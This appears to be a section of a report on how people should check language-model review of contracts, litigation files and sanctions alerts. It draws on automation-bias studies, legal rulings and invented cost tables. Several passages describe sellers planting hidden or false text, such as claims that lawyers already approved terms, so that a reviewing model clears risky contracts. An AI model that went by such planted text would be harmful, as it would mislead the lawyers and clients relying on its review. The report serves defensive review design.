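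A rate per document is also less meaningful in a data room, because a single seller supplies all the files. Résumés come from separate applicants, so if 1% contain hidden text, an employer who receives 1,000 can expect about 10 that do. But a seller who is willing to plant text can put it in every important contract. A law firm could find nothing in 50 deals with honest sellers and then find 40 altered contracts in the next deal.

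The penalties may also have the least effect on the text that is hardest to detect. Spader treated the hiding as evidence of bad intent, because Elliott could have addressed an AI system openly. A visible sentence stating that both sides' lawyers have already approved the liability terms gives a court no such evidence. If the statement is false, its author can call it a leftover drafting note, and the other side would have to prove otherwise.

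## Experiments on people who check machine output

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a person to notice when the model is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people machine advice that contains deliberate errors and counting how many of the errors they accept. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with lawyers or compliance analysts reviewing documents. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer's certification that they checked AI output shows that a review took place but not that it was effective. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, by Holmstrom and Peters, proposes two experiments on auditors but has no results yet. Most of the evidence therefore comes from medicine, although one study of court files is close to document review.

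### Law students checking court files

A US court can give a creditor a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks debt collection files of about 55 pages each against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites passages from the file. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers didn't plant any of the assistant's mistakes.

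Students with the assistant were 26% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The table, calculated from the published precision and recall, divides their errors into misses (accepting a requirement that the file failed) and false flags (rejecting one that it met). Each group completed 204 case reviews.

| Requirement | Defects | Misses, alone | Misses, with assistant | False flags, alone | False flags, with assistant |
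|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Two requirements with no defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 | 145 | 77 |

Recall rose from 75% to 84%, but 68 of the 76 errors avoided were false flags. The other eight were misses, and six of those came from one requirement. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of help reduces false flags, but weaker evidence that it reduces misses. The website also marked unfinished requirements as satisfied. This may have added misses for the group without the assistant, which was slower.

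Assisted students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they lost less from this than they gained from correct recommendations. On six of the seven requirements they did slightly better than the assistant alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

Court staff might benefit more than the students did. They spend about four minutes on a case, and the court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

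### Accepting wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause: errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the machine didn't flag. In document review, a lawyer might accept a false flag, or might skim a contract because the model found nothing in it. If nobody opens the cleared documents, the firm has accepted all of the model's advice about them.

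Some of the largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, rating 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

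Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with correct advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably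 larger.

Every physician in that trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice left them less accurate than they had been without help. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide correctly.

Other experiments found smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that West Point cadets followed wrong advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, and members of the public 18.2%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they abandoned a correct initial judgment for wrong advice 38 times and corrected a wrong initial judgment 29 times. The paper reports a 7% rate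 of automation bias, which is 38 divided by all 560 assessments. Some of those assessments came with correct advice, so the rate among those with wrong advice must have been higher.

People seem to resist wrong advice better in their own field. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four that did not had experts doing tasks like their normal work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker effects. Many of the others used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and have no stake in the answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but it did not test how they responded to deliberate errors.

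The effort needed to check an answer probably matters more for document review than any of these averages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A clearance usually takes more work to check than a flag, so lawyers with the same tendency would accept wrong clearances more readily than false flags.

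### Missing rare problems

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when no machine is advising them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that people missed 42% of targets that appeared in half of the trials and 60% of those that appeared in a tenth. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

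Reviewing a contract differs from searching an image, partly because a lawyer can reread a clause. The experiment closest to reading is probably *No stone unturned*, in which people rotated virtual cubes to look for a T shape on one of the sides. They missed more targets when 10% of the trials contained one than when 50% did, even though they spent no less time on the trials without a target. If document review works the same way, reviewers would miss more errors when errors are rare, and a manager couldn't detect this by checking how long reviewers spend on each file.

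The effect can occur when people check either flagged or cleared documents, depending on how rare real problems are among them. In the invented collection of 10,000 documents, 27% of the flagged documents had a problem, compared with 0.21% of the cleared ones, so a lawyer who reads a sample of cleared documents is much more exposed to the effect than one who reads flagged documents. People who check sanctions alerts are also exposed, because real matches are rare even among the alerts.

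This weakens what a team can conclude from a clean sample of cleared documents. If the lawyer who reads the sample misses 30% of problems, as the searchers did with rare targets, the 1% limit from a clean sample of 300 rises to about 1.4%.

One remedy is to mix in known cases and tell people afterwards whether they found them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that this reduced misses. But when people looked for two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the known cases. Eye tracking showed that the known cases drew people's attention to the features of the more frequent target without making them inspect more items. A lawyer who keeps finding seeded change-of-control clauses may therefore get better at spotting those but not at spotting an unusual indemnity. *Comparing Breast Screening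 Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better for finding targets than having two people screen each image.

### Losing trust after false alarms

Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore a warning system, an effect often called alarm fatigue. It directly affects only how people treat flagged documents, since a cleared document raises no alarm. There is little evidence on alarm fatigue in document review. *Trusting the Tool* notes that research on automation in general often attributes disuse of a system to false alarms, but measurements for lawyers and compliance analysts seem to be lacking.

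Interviews with three fraud analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) suggest how people might come to check a system's output less. One analyst said that if the software's explanation of a transaction didn't make sense, they would stop using the explanations, which made them much faster. Another read every explanation carefully but expected to speed up as they came to trust them. Making a system more reliable by reducing false alarms could therefore lead people to check it less.

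*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month-long deployment in which three anti-money-laundering analysts said that explanations written by a language model reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. This could mean that the explanations were helpful or that the analysts were checking less. Only a test that included some wrong explanations could distinguish between these possibilities.

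People also reject good advice for other reasons. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments on auditors' reluctance to rely on AI-supported advice. The researchers link this reluctance to worries about changing skill requirements. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes one study in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time and several others in which judges often overrode them. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they were better at using information it lacked. When a reviewer dismisses a correct flag, the result is the same as if the model had missed the document.

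An experiment on alarm fatigue would have to separate it from the effect of rarity, since a queue full of false alarms also contains few real problems. Researchers could give two groups the same documents in the same order but show flags to only one group. If that group missed more problems, rarity alone couldn't explain the difference.

### Showing reasons and citations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, either without help or with GPT-4's answer in one of the three formats. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation with the diagnosis was correct.

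| What the radiologist saw | Model's accuracy | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of those without help and 7.2 points ahead of those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a diagnosis alone.

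The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so part of the gain came from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The advantage remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's errors. The study had 20 cases, so the rates for wrong diagnoses are based on only four to seven cases per format, and those cases differed between formats.

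Reasons can also be misleading about the decision itself, as when Qwen gave correct assessments alongside wrong decisions in the sanctions test.

Citations have a better record because the reader can compare the answer with the source. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant with this in mind, but they didn't test a version without citations, so their results don't show how much the citations contributed. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

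Most of the requirements in the default judgment study were for things the file had to contain, such as evidence of the last payment, so the assistant could support a clearance by citing that evidence. The benefit may not carry over to reviews where clearing a contract means finding that it lacks a certain kind of clause, because the assistant would have nothing to cite.

Another approach is to warn people when the advice may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the effects of the two signals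 can't be separated. Text planted in a hostile document could also mislead the three rating models, and the traffic light would then make a wrong clearance more convincing.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis and barely helped afterwards. The two findings are compatible, since people who have already decided may be less likely to follow any advice, right or wrong.

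People who decide before seeing a model's answer can still be misled by it. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up 38 correct initial judgments, and the litigation expert who changed some of his decisions after seeing aiR's explanations had also first decided without them. Recording the first decision shows how often people change their minds and in which direction. But the reviewer has to read the document before seeing the model's answer, which removes most of the time saved by using the model.

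Using AI early in a task may also help people learn. In a randomised trial described in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law students who used AI early in a legal task did better later, even without it. The trial measured their legal reasoning, not how often they caught a model's mistakes.

### Two readers, and software that assigns them

If two readers each find 70% of problems and their misses are unrelated, together they will find 91%. In practice they tend to miss the same problems, because some are hard for anyone to see. Germany's breast screening programme has two radiologists read every mammogram, yet it detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Two lawyers who misunderstand a request in the same way would also miss many of the same documents.

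Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so the trial tested both uses together.

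*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the earlier figures for detected cancers and workload.

| | Double reading | AI support |
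|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Recall (called sensitivity in medicine) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 100% | 56% |

This is strong evidence that software can allow fewer readings without more misses, at least in breast screening. The evidence that it reduced misses is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for interval cancers ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, and the researchers had set 20% more as the most they would accept. About two thirds of the rise in recall came from finding more cancers at screening, and a third came from fewer interval cancers.

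At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results don't support letting software clear documents without a person. Misses were also easier to find in the trial than in most document reviews, because undetected cancers often cause symptoms within two years. Some misses may still have stayed hidden. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, but by the end 7.95 per 1,000 had been found with AI support and 6.76 with double reading. The difference may include slow-growing cancers that double reading missed and that hadn't yet caused symptoms.

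Unlike a tumour, a person writing a contract can also adapt to the software, by planting text to make the contract look low-risk. In a system modelled on MASAI, that would remove the second reader from the documents that most need one. The remaining reader would also see the low score and might read less carefully. Even without deception, the software gives many missed cancers a low score. In Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers.

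A hostile author has less to gain when the software is an extra reader. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI results, and the software acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than conventional double reading. In document review, an author who fooled the third reader would avoid the extra check, but two people would still read the document. This arrangement gives up all the reading time that MASAI saved.

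## How to arrange human checking of flagged and cleared documents

A firm that reviews documents with a language model has to decide which of them people will also read. People can read everything, only what the model flags, or something in between. The best choice depends on how serious a miss would be, how well people review documents, and whether anyone has a motive to mislead the model.

### Four arrangements and their cost

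The invented collection from earlier sections has 10,000 documents, of which 200 have a problem. The model flags 180 of those 200 along with 490 harmless documents, and clears the other 9,330.

Under full reading, a person reads all 10,000 documents with the model's flags and quotations on screen. Under flags only, a person reads only the 670 flagged documents. Under flags plus a sample, a person also reads 300 documents drawn at random from the cleared pile. Under the last arrangement, the model can't clear a document alone, so a fixed rule must also find each unflagged document harmless or a person must read it. Suppose 6,000 of the unflagged documents are word-for-word copies of a standard form that the lawyers have already approved. Software can confirm this by comparing the texts, which leaves 4,000 documents for people to read.

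The table assumes that people read 40 documents an hour, roughly the pace of the human team in the Redgrave study. Contracts take longer, which would raise all the hours in proportion. The table also assumes that readers recognise 90% of the problems in flagged documents but only 70% of those in unflagged ones, because people miss more when problems are rare; both rates are invented. The last column assumes that 100 of the 200 problem documents contain planted text and that the model flags none of those 100.

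| Arrangement | Documents read | Hours | Problems found, out of 200 | Problems found with planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading with machine help | 10,000 | 250 | 176 | 158 |
| Flags only | 670 | 17 | 162 | 81 |
| Flags plus a random sample of 300 | 970 | 24 | 162 | 83 |
| Model never clears alone | 4,000 | 100 | 176 | 158 |

Full reading finds 14 more problems than checking flags only but takes 233 more hours, or about 17 hours per extra problem. That time may be worth spending to find a clause that could stop a company purchase, but hardly to find one more routine email in a lawsuit. When documents contain planted text, the figure falls to about three hours per extra problem, but the team has to choose an arrangement without knowing whether such text is present. Judging by the law students who checked court files, machine help might cut the 250 hours of full reading by a fifth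 to a quarter, but full reading would still take by far the most time.

The random sample catches almost no misses itself, but it can warn the team that there may be many more. On average, a reader would find 0.45 misses in a sample from the ordinary collection and 2.5 in one from the manipulated collection. If the team investigates whenever a sample contains two or more, it will investigate about 70% of the time for the manipulated collection and 8% for the ordinary one. Investigating could mean reading the other 9,120 cleared documents, which would take another 228 hours, so the sample is of little use to a team without time to investigate.

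Never letting the model clear documents alone finds as many problems as having people read everything, in less than half the time, but only because a rule handled 6,000 documents. If every contract in a collection is different, no such rule exists and the two arrangements take the same time. People may also approve the model's suggestion without reading properly, especially if disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. The firm would then get the same results as if people checked only the flagged documents, while paying for far more hours.

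### When more people don't add safety

The table assumes fairly good readers. If readers wrongly rejected 34% of the problem documents, as the Redgrave reviewers did with responsive documents, they would confirm only 119 of the 180 that the model flagged. Adding these readers would raise the number of missed problems from 20 to 81.

This is the best argument for more automation, and it is strongest in litigation, where a party can hand over the documents the model marks responsive without a first-pass reading. The party would still need a separate check to withhold its lawyers' confidential letters. The argument is weaker in due diligence, because a flag is useless until a lawyer has read the clause and decided what to do about it.

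A firm can keep its readers and still limit the damage by letting one reader confirm a flag but requiring two to dismiss it. If the two readers' mistakes are unrelated, they will wrongly dismiss about 12% of the 180 problem documents and confirm the other 159. Real readers tend to make the same mistakes, so the number confirmed would fall somewhere between 119 and 159. The second person would read only the documents the first reader dismissed, which number at most 551 and would take about 14 hours.

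Adding another model may also be a better use of money than adding more people. Suppose a different model reads the 9,330 cleared documents and flags half of the 20 misses and 5% of the harmless documents. A person then has 476 more documents to read, which takes 12 hours. If people recognize 70% of the problems they read, that person finds seven more, at less than two hours each. If people read all the cleared documents instead, they would find 14, at 17 hours each.

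The second model's success rate is also invented, and the saving disappears if both models miss the same things. Planted text makes shared misses more likely, because wording that misleads one model often misleads others. Lawyers and models make mistakes for different reasons, so even an inaccurate human reader can catch documents that a good model was misled into clearing. Removing people is therefore easiest to justify where nobody gains from a wrong clearance and the firm has measured the model's recall on similar documents.

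### Checks that software can make

Some decisions don't need a language model. A&O Shearman's *AI In EDiscovery* (2026) recommends filters on dates, senders and file types for tasks such as finding the emails between key people around an important event, because filters can be more reliable than a model's inference. It also cites transparency as an advantage of keyword searches, since a term is either present or not. In the sanctions test, the fixed rule compared dates more reliably than the models did, which supports using rules for dates.

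A rule can still fail if it relies on poor information. The search for similar names was a rule, and it missed more listed people than any of the models did. A firm that clears standard forms by rule should compare the full text rather than the file name, because a seller can give any contract a familiar name.

Software can also check whether a decision follows from the reasons given for it, which would have caught most of Qwen's misses in the sanctions test. This requires the model to return its findings and its decision in separate fields. For a contract, one field could record whether the model found a liability cap and another whether it cleared the document. The check doesn't help when the finding and the decision are both wrong, as with most of DeepSeek's misses.

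It is best to compare the visible page with the extracted text before the review, so that hidden words don't reach the model unnoticed. At the prices in the résumé study, checking 10,000 documents would cost about $1 with the cheaper detector and $134 with the full page comparison. Contracts would cost more because they are longer, but still very little compared with a lawyer's time.

When any of these checks finds planted text, sending the document to a person is safer than having software delete the text and let the model continue. The software may have missed other planted text in the same file, and the planted words may show what the author wanted to hide. The author may also have done it more than once. In the Connecticut case, the litigant hid more text after the court had warned against it. A confirmed find is therefore a good reason for people to read the other documents from the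 same source, including those the model cleared. The evidence for this is a few court cases, not an experiment, but the extra reading takes little time when finds are rare.

Many of the passages found will be innocent, and a person can usually recognise these quickly. A scope claim takes longer to check, because the reviewer has to ask the lawyers who supposedly approved the terms or obtain the side letter that supposedly contains them.

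### Choosing which documents people should check

A quality sample should come from the whole collection, including documents people have already read, because those accounted for nearly all of the Redgrave team's misses. In the invented collection, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 problem documents. If the review had found 16 of these, its estimated recall would be 80%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A team can learn more from reading the same number of documents if it samples those dismissed by readers and those cleared by the model separately. If readers dismiss all 490 false flags and 18 real problems, about 3.5% of the dismissed documents have a problem, compared with 0.2% of the cleared ones.

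Random sampling works poorly against someone who manipulates only a few documents. Suppose a seller plants text in the three contracts with the worst clauses, and the model clears them. A random sample of 300 from the 9,330 cleared documents has a 9% chance of including any of the three. For a 95% chance, the team would have to read about 5,900 documents. The smaller sample still gives a sound estimate of the elusion rate, which barely changes when three more documents are wrongly cleared. But the elusion rate counts every miss equally, and these three could cost more than all the others together.

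Risk-based selection means choosing documents because a miss there would be expensive or is more likely. In a company purchase, a team might have lawyers read all of these, even when the model has cleared them:

- the 200 contracts worth the most money
- contracts that the other side drafted or changed shortly before the sale
- unusual types of contract, because, as Bloomberg Government warns, platforms trained on standard commercial contracts can miss subtle risks in specialised provisions
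- files with missing or damaged text
- documents on which two models, or two runs of one model, disagreed.

If the seller's three contracts are among the 200 largest, reading them all takes five hours at the pace assumed above. A reader who recognises each problem 70% of the time would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the three.

A seller who can guess the criteria for selecting risky documents can avoid them, for example by moving a bad clause into a small contract. Sellers can't avoid random selection this way, so a team needs both methods and has to keep their results separate. Suppose lawyers find two misses among 200 documents selected for risk and none in a random sample of 300 from the other 9,130. By the rule of three, up to about 91 of those 9,130 could be misses. Pooling the results would give two misses in 500 documents, which suggests about 37 in the whole cleared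 pile, but that estimate would be invalid because the team chose 200 of the 500 for their risk.

The team adds test documents with known problems to the review without telling the readers, then counts how many the model flags and how many of those the readers confirm. These counts give estimates of the rates assumed in the table above, which neither method can measure. Thirty test documents are enough for a rough estimate. If readers recognise 27 of them, their true recognition rate is probably between 73% and 98%.

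Some test documents should contain planted text, including scope claims, because a model that finds ordinary problems may still miss manipulated ones. The test documents should also contain different kinds of problems, because known cases in the visual search experiments helped mainly with the most frequent kind of target. Nobody appears to have tested the method on people reading contracts, so it is more dependable as a measurement than as a way to keep them attentive.

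### Sending uncertain documents to lawyers

The system can also send a document to a human reviewer when the model is unsure. Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) simulated this for privilege review in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*. In privilege review, lawyers look for confidential communications between lawyer and client before a party hands over its documents. If the review misses a privileged document and marks it for release, the other side may read it, and the party may lose the right to keep it secret.

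Four Google researchers used 5,000 artificial documents that two attorneys had labelled. An agent built on GPT-4o classified each document ten times, and the system measured how much the answers varied. If the variation exceeded a threshold, the document went to an attorney. A lower threshold sends more documents to attorneys.

| Threshold | Documents sent to attorneys | Privileged documents marked for release | Reported recall |
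|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0% | 8.3% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% | 92% |
| Attorneys read everything | 100% | 0.4% | 96% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the share of privileged documents marked for release fell by 61%, and attorneys reviewed under a quarter of the documents. The gains shrink as attorneys read more. Sending them the most uncertain 12% of documents lowered the risk by 3.2 percentage points, while adding the most certain 52% lowered it by only 1.3. Sinha and colleagues estimate that the 0.5 threshold saves 76% of attorney hours "at comparable" risk, but the risk at that threshold is 3.2%, eight times the 0.4% for full attorney review.

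The figures are hard to reconcile. If recall refers to privileged documents, a recall of 74% means that the agent missed 26% of them, not 8.3%. Reading the risk as a share of all documents doesn't resolve this, because about 32% of the collection would then have to be privileged in the first row and 10% in the last, although the collection was the same. Going by recall, the share of privileged documents missed fell from 26% to 12%, a reduction of 54%.

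The simulation also assumes that attorneys are almost perfect, releasing only 0.4% of privileged documents when they read everything. If attorneys recognised only two thirds of the privileged documents that escalation would otherwise have saved, the risk would fall to about 4.9% instead of 3.2%, a reduction of 41% rather than 61%. The labels and the manual review both came from attorneys, and the researchers didn't measure how often attorneys disagree. They also tested several safeguards together without measuring what each contributed. They call the results preliminary and note that artificial documents may lack the jargon, encoded attachments and many-sided correspondence of real ones. The simulation makes it plausible that escalating uncertain documents helps, but a firm can't expect a 61% reduction in its own review.

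Asking for ten answers also takes time. With all requests running in parallel, the agent needed 14.2 seconds per document, or about 39 hours for 10,000 documents. Running the requests one after another would take about five minutes per document, or roughly five weeks for all 10,000.

Escalation by uncertainty has a more basic weakness against planted text. If a planted sentence misleads the model every time, all ten answers agree and the document isn't escalated. The same happens when software fails to extract a clause and the model never receives it. Uncertainty can help a firm decide which documents people should check, but it can't replace random samples or risk-based selection.

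### European rules on human intervention

Article 76(5) of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation allows banks and other covered businesses to make decisions with AI, on three conditions. The data the AI uses must come from the bank's checks on its customers. The customer must be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity. Certain decisions also need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure they are accurate and appropriate. These include taking on, keeping or refusing a customer, carrying out or refusing a one-off transaction, and changing how closely the bank checks the customer.

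According to Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, the regulation applies from 10 July 2027 and also covers lawyers, notaries and estate agents. Until then, nobody can say with confidence how supervisors will interpret it. The relevant article of the regulation doesn't define "meaningful", but it covers decisions to accept a customer as well as to refuse one. A bank that let a model clear a sanctions alert and then opened the account without involving a person would therefore probably break the rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that closes an alert about an existing customer's payments, because the article doesn't mention alerts.

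The right to challenge a decision mainly protects against false flags, because a sanctioned person whom the bank wrongly accepts has no reason to complain. Article 77 does more to expose misses. When a bank assesses whether activity is suspicious, it must record the information it considered and the result, even if it decides not to report anything. It must normally keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends, so an auditor could sample the assessments that led to no report.

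Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has more detailed requirements, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications and some systems that help judges. It doesn't include contract review, document review for a private party in a lawsuit, or a bank's sanctions screening, so Article 14 usually won't apply to the three jobs in this report. An amendment has also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

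### What American courts expect of lawyers

Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign that a discovery response rests on a reasonable inquiry, but the lawyer doesn't have to read every document. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* argues that when a model reads most of the documents, whether the inquiry was reasonable depends on the prompts, the sampling and the validation records. A lawyer who can't explain those will have trouble defending the signature.

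Courts object when a lawyer adds no judgment to an AI's output. In *White v. Walmart*, decided in Indiana in April 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer fed Walmart's responses to an AI program, which found fault with every one, and passed its list of supposed defects to the court. The judge held that relying only on AI did not meet the lawyer's duty to try to settle the dispute in good faith first, as National Law Review's *Indiana Federal Court Finds You Cannot Rely on AI* reports. The lawyer's mistake was passing on unchecked flags, so lawyers can also get into trouble when a model flags too much.

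The leading decision on using a model to clear documents is *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in the federal court for Northern California. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler signed the order on 30 June 2026. LinkedIn had narrowed its files to 204,444 documents with 25 search strings and was using Relativity's aiR to make the final decisions on them. People checked samples from each category of result. This required less human reading than any of the four arrangements above, because nobody had to read all the flagged documents for responsiveness.

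The plaintiffs asked for the estimated elusion rate, the error rate and the number of people checking the model. Beeler refused because the parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using technology-assisted review, and she treated aiR as a form of it. She also held that a party who wants to examine the other side's review process must show a "specific deficiency" in the documents it received, and that the size of the collection wasn't one, according to the extracts in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). The plaintiffs also wanted LinkedIn to run aiR on all the files of 19 employees without a keyword search first. Beeler refused that too, because the files of two of those employees alone came to about 800 gigabytes and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that any search string was too narrow.

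Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls the order the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. As a judge, Peck wrote the 2012 opinion that first approved the older technology-assisted review. But he notes that the plaintiffs never challenged aiR's role in making those decisions, so the court didn't have to weigh arguments about it. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, think LinkedIn's sampling and validation made its process defensible. The court refused to make LinkedIn disclose the resulting figures, so the order gives no evidence of how many documents aiR missed.

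The plaintiffs are required to show a deficiency, which is hard because they receive only the documents that the review selected. ComplexDiscovery points out that only LinkedIn has the data needed to measure elusion. The plaintiffs can look for indirect signs, such as a reply whose original email LinkedIn never handed over, or a document missing from LinkedIn's production that they obtained elsewhere, but a review that misses whole conversations would leave few such signs.

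Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on disclosure at the start. About a week before *Schulte*, the parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in the same district, agreed to share their prompts, validation results and elusion rates. They also agreed to let the receiving side sample the excluded documents, which is a particularly strong check because that side's lawyers have a strong incentive to find misses. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) contrasts this agreement with the one in *Schulte*, which dated from 2023 and contained no terms for language models.

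*Schulte* doesn't bind other courts, and a party with evidence of missing documents could get a different result. ComplexDiscovery found no further order on the search strings by early August 2026, and A&O Shearman was still citing the decision as good authority in November. In Britain, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. It accepted using such tools to help human reviewers, under rigorous checks, which is narrower than letting the tools make the final decisions.

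A firm should keep its prompts and test results even where no opponent can demand them yet. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Twigger, 2026) reports a district judge's ruling that the prompts used to choose documents for an expert witness are part of the basis for her opinions. In that case, nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. According to Mondaq's *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden*, prosecutors also often ask companies how their AI review works, and companies under investigation have fewer procedural protections than parties to a civil lawsuit. A company would need to have measured its elusion rate to give prosecutors that figure.
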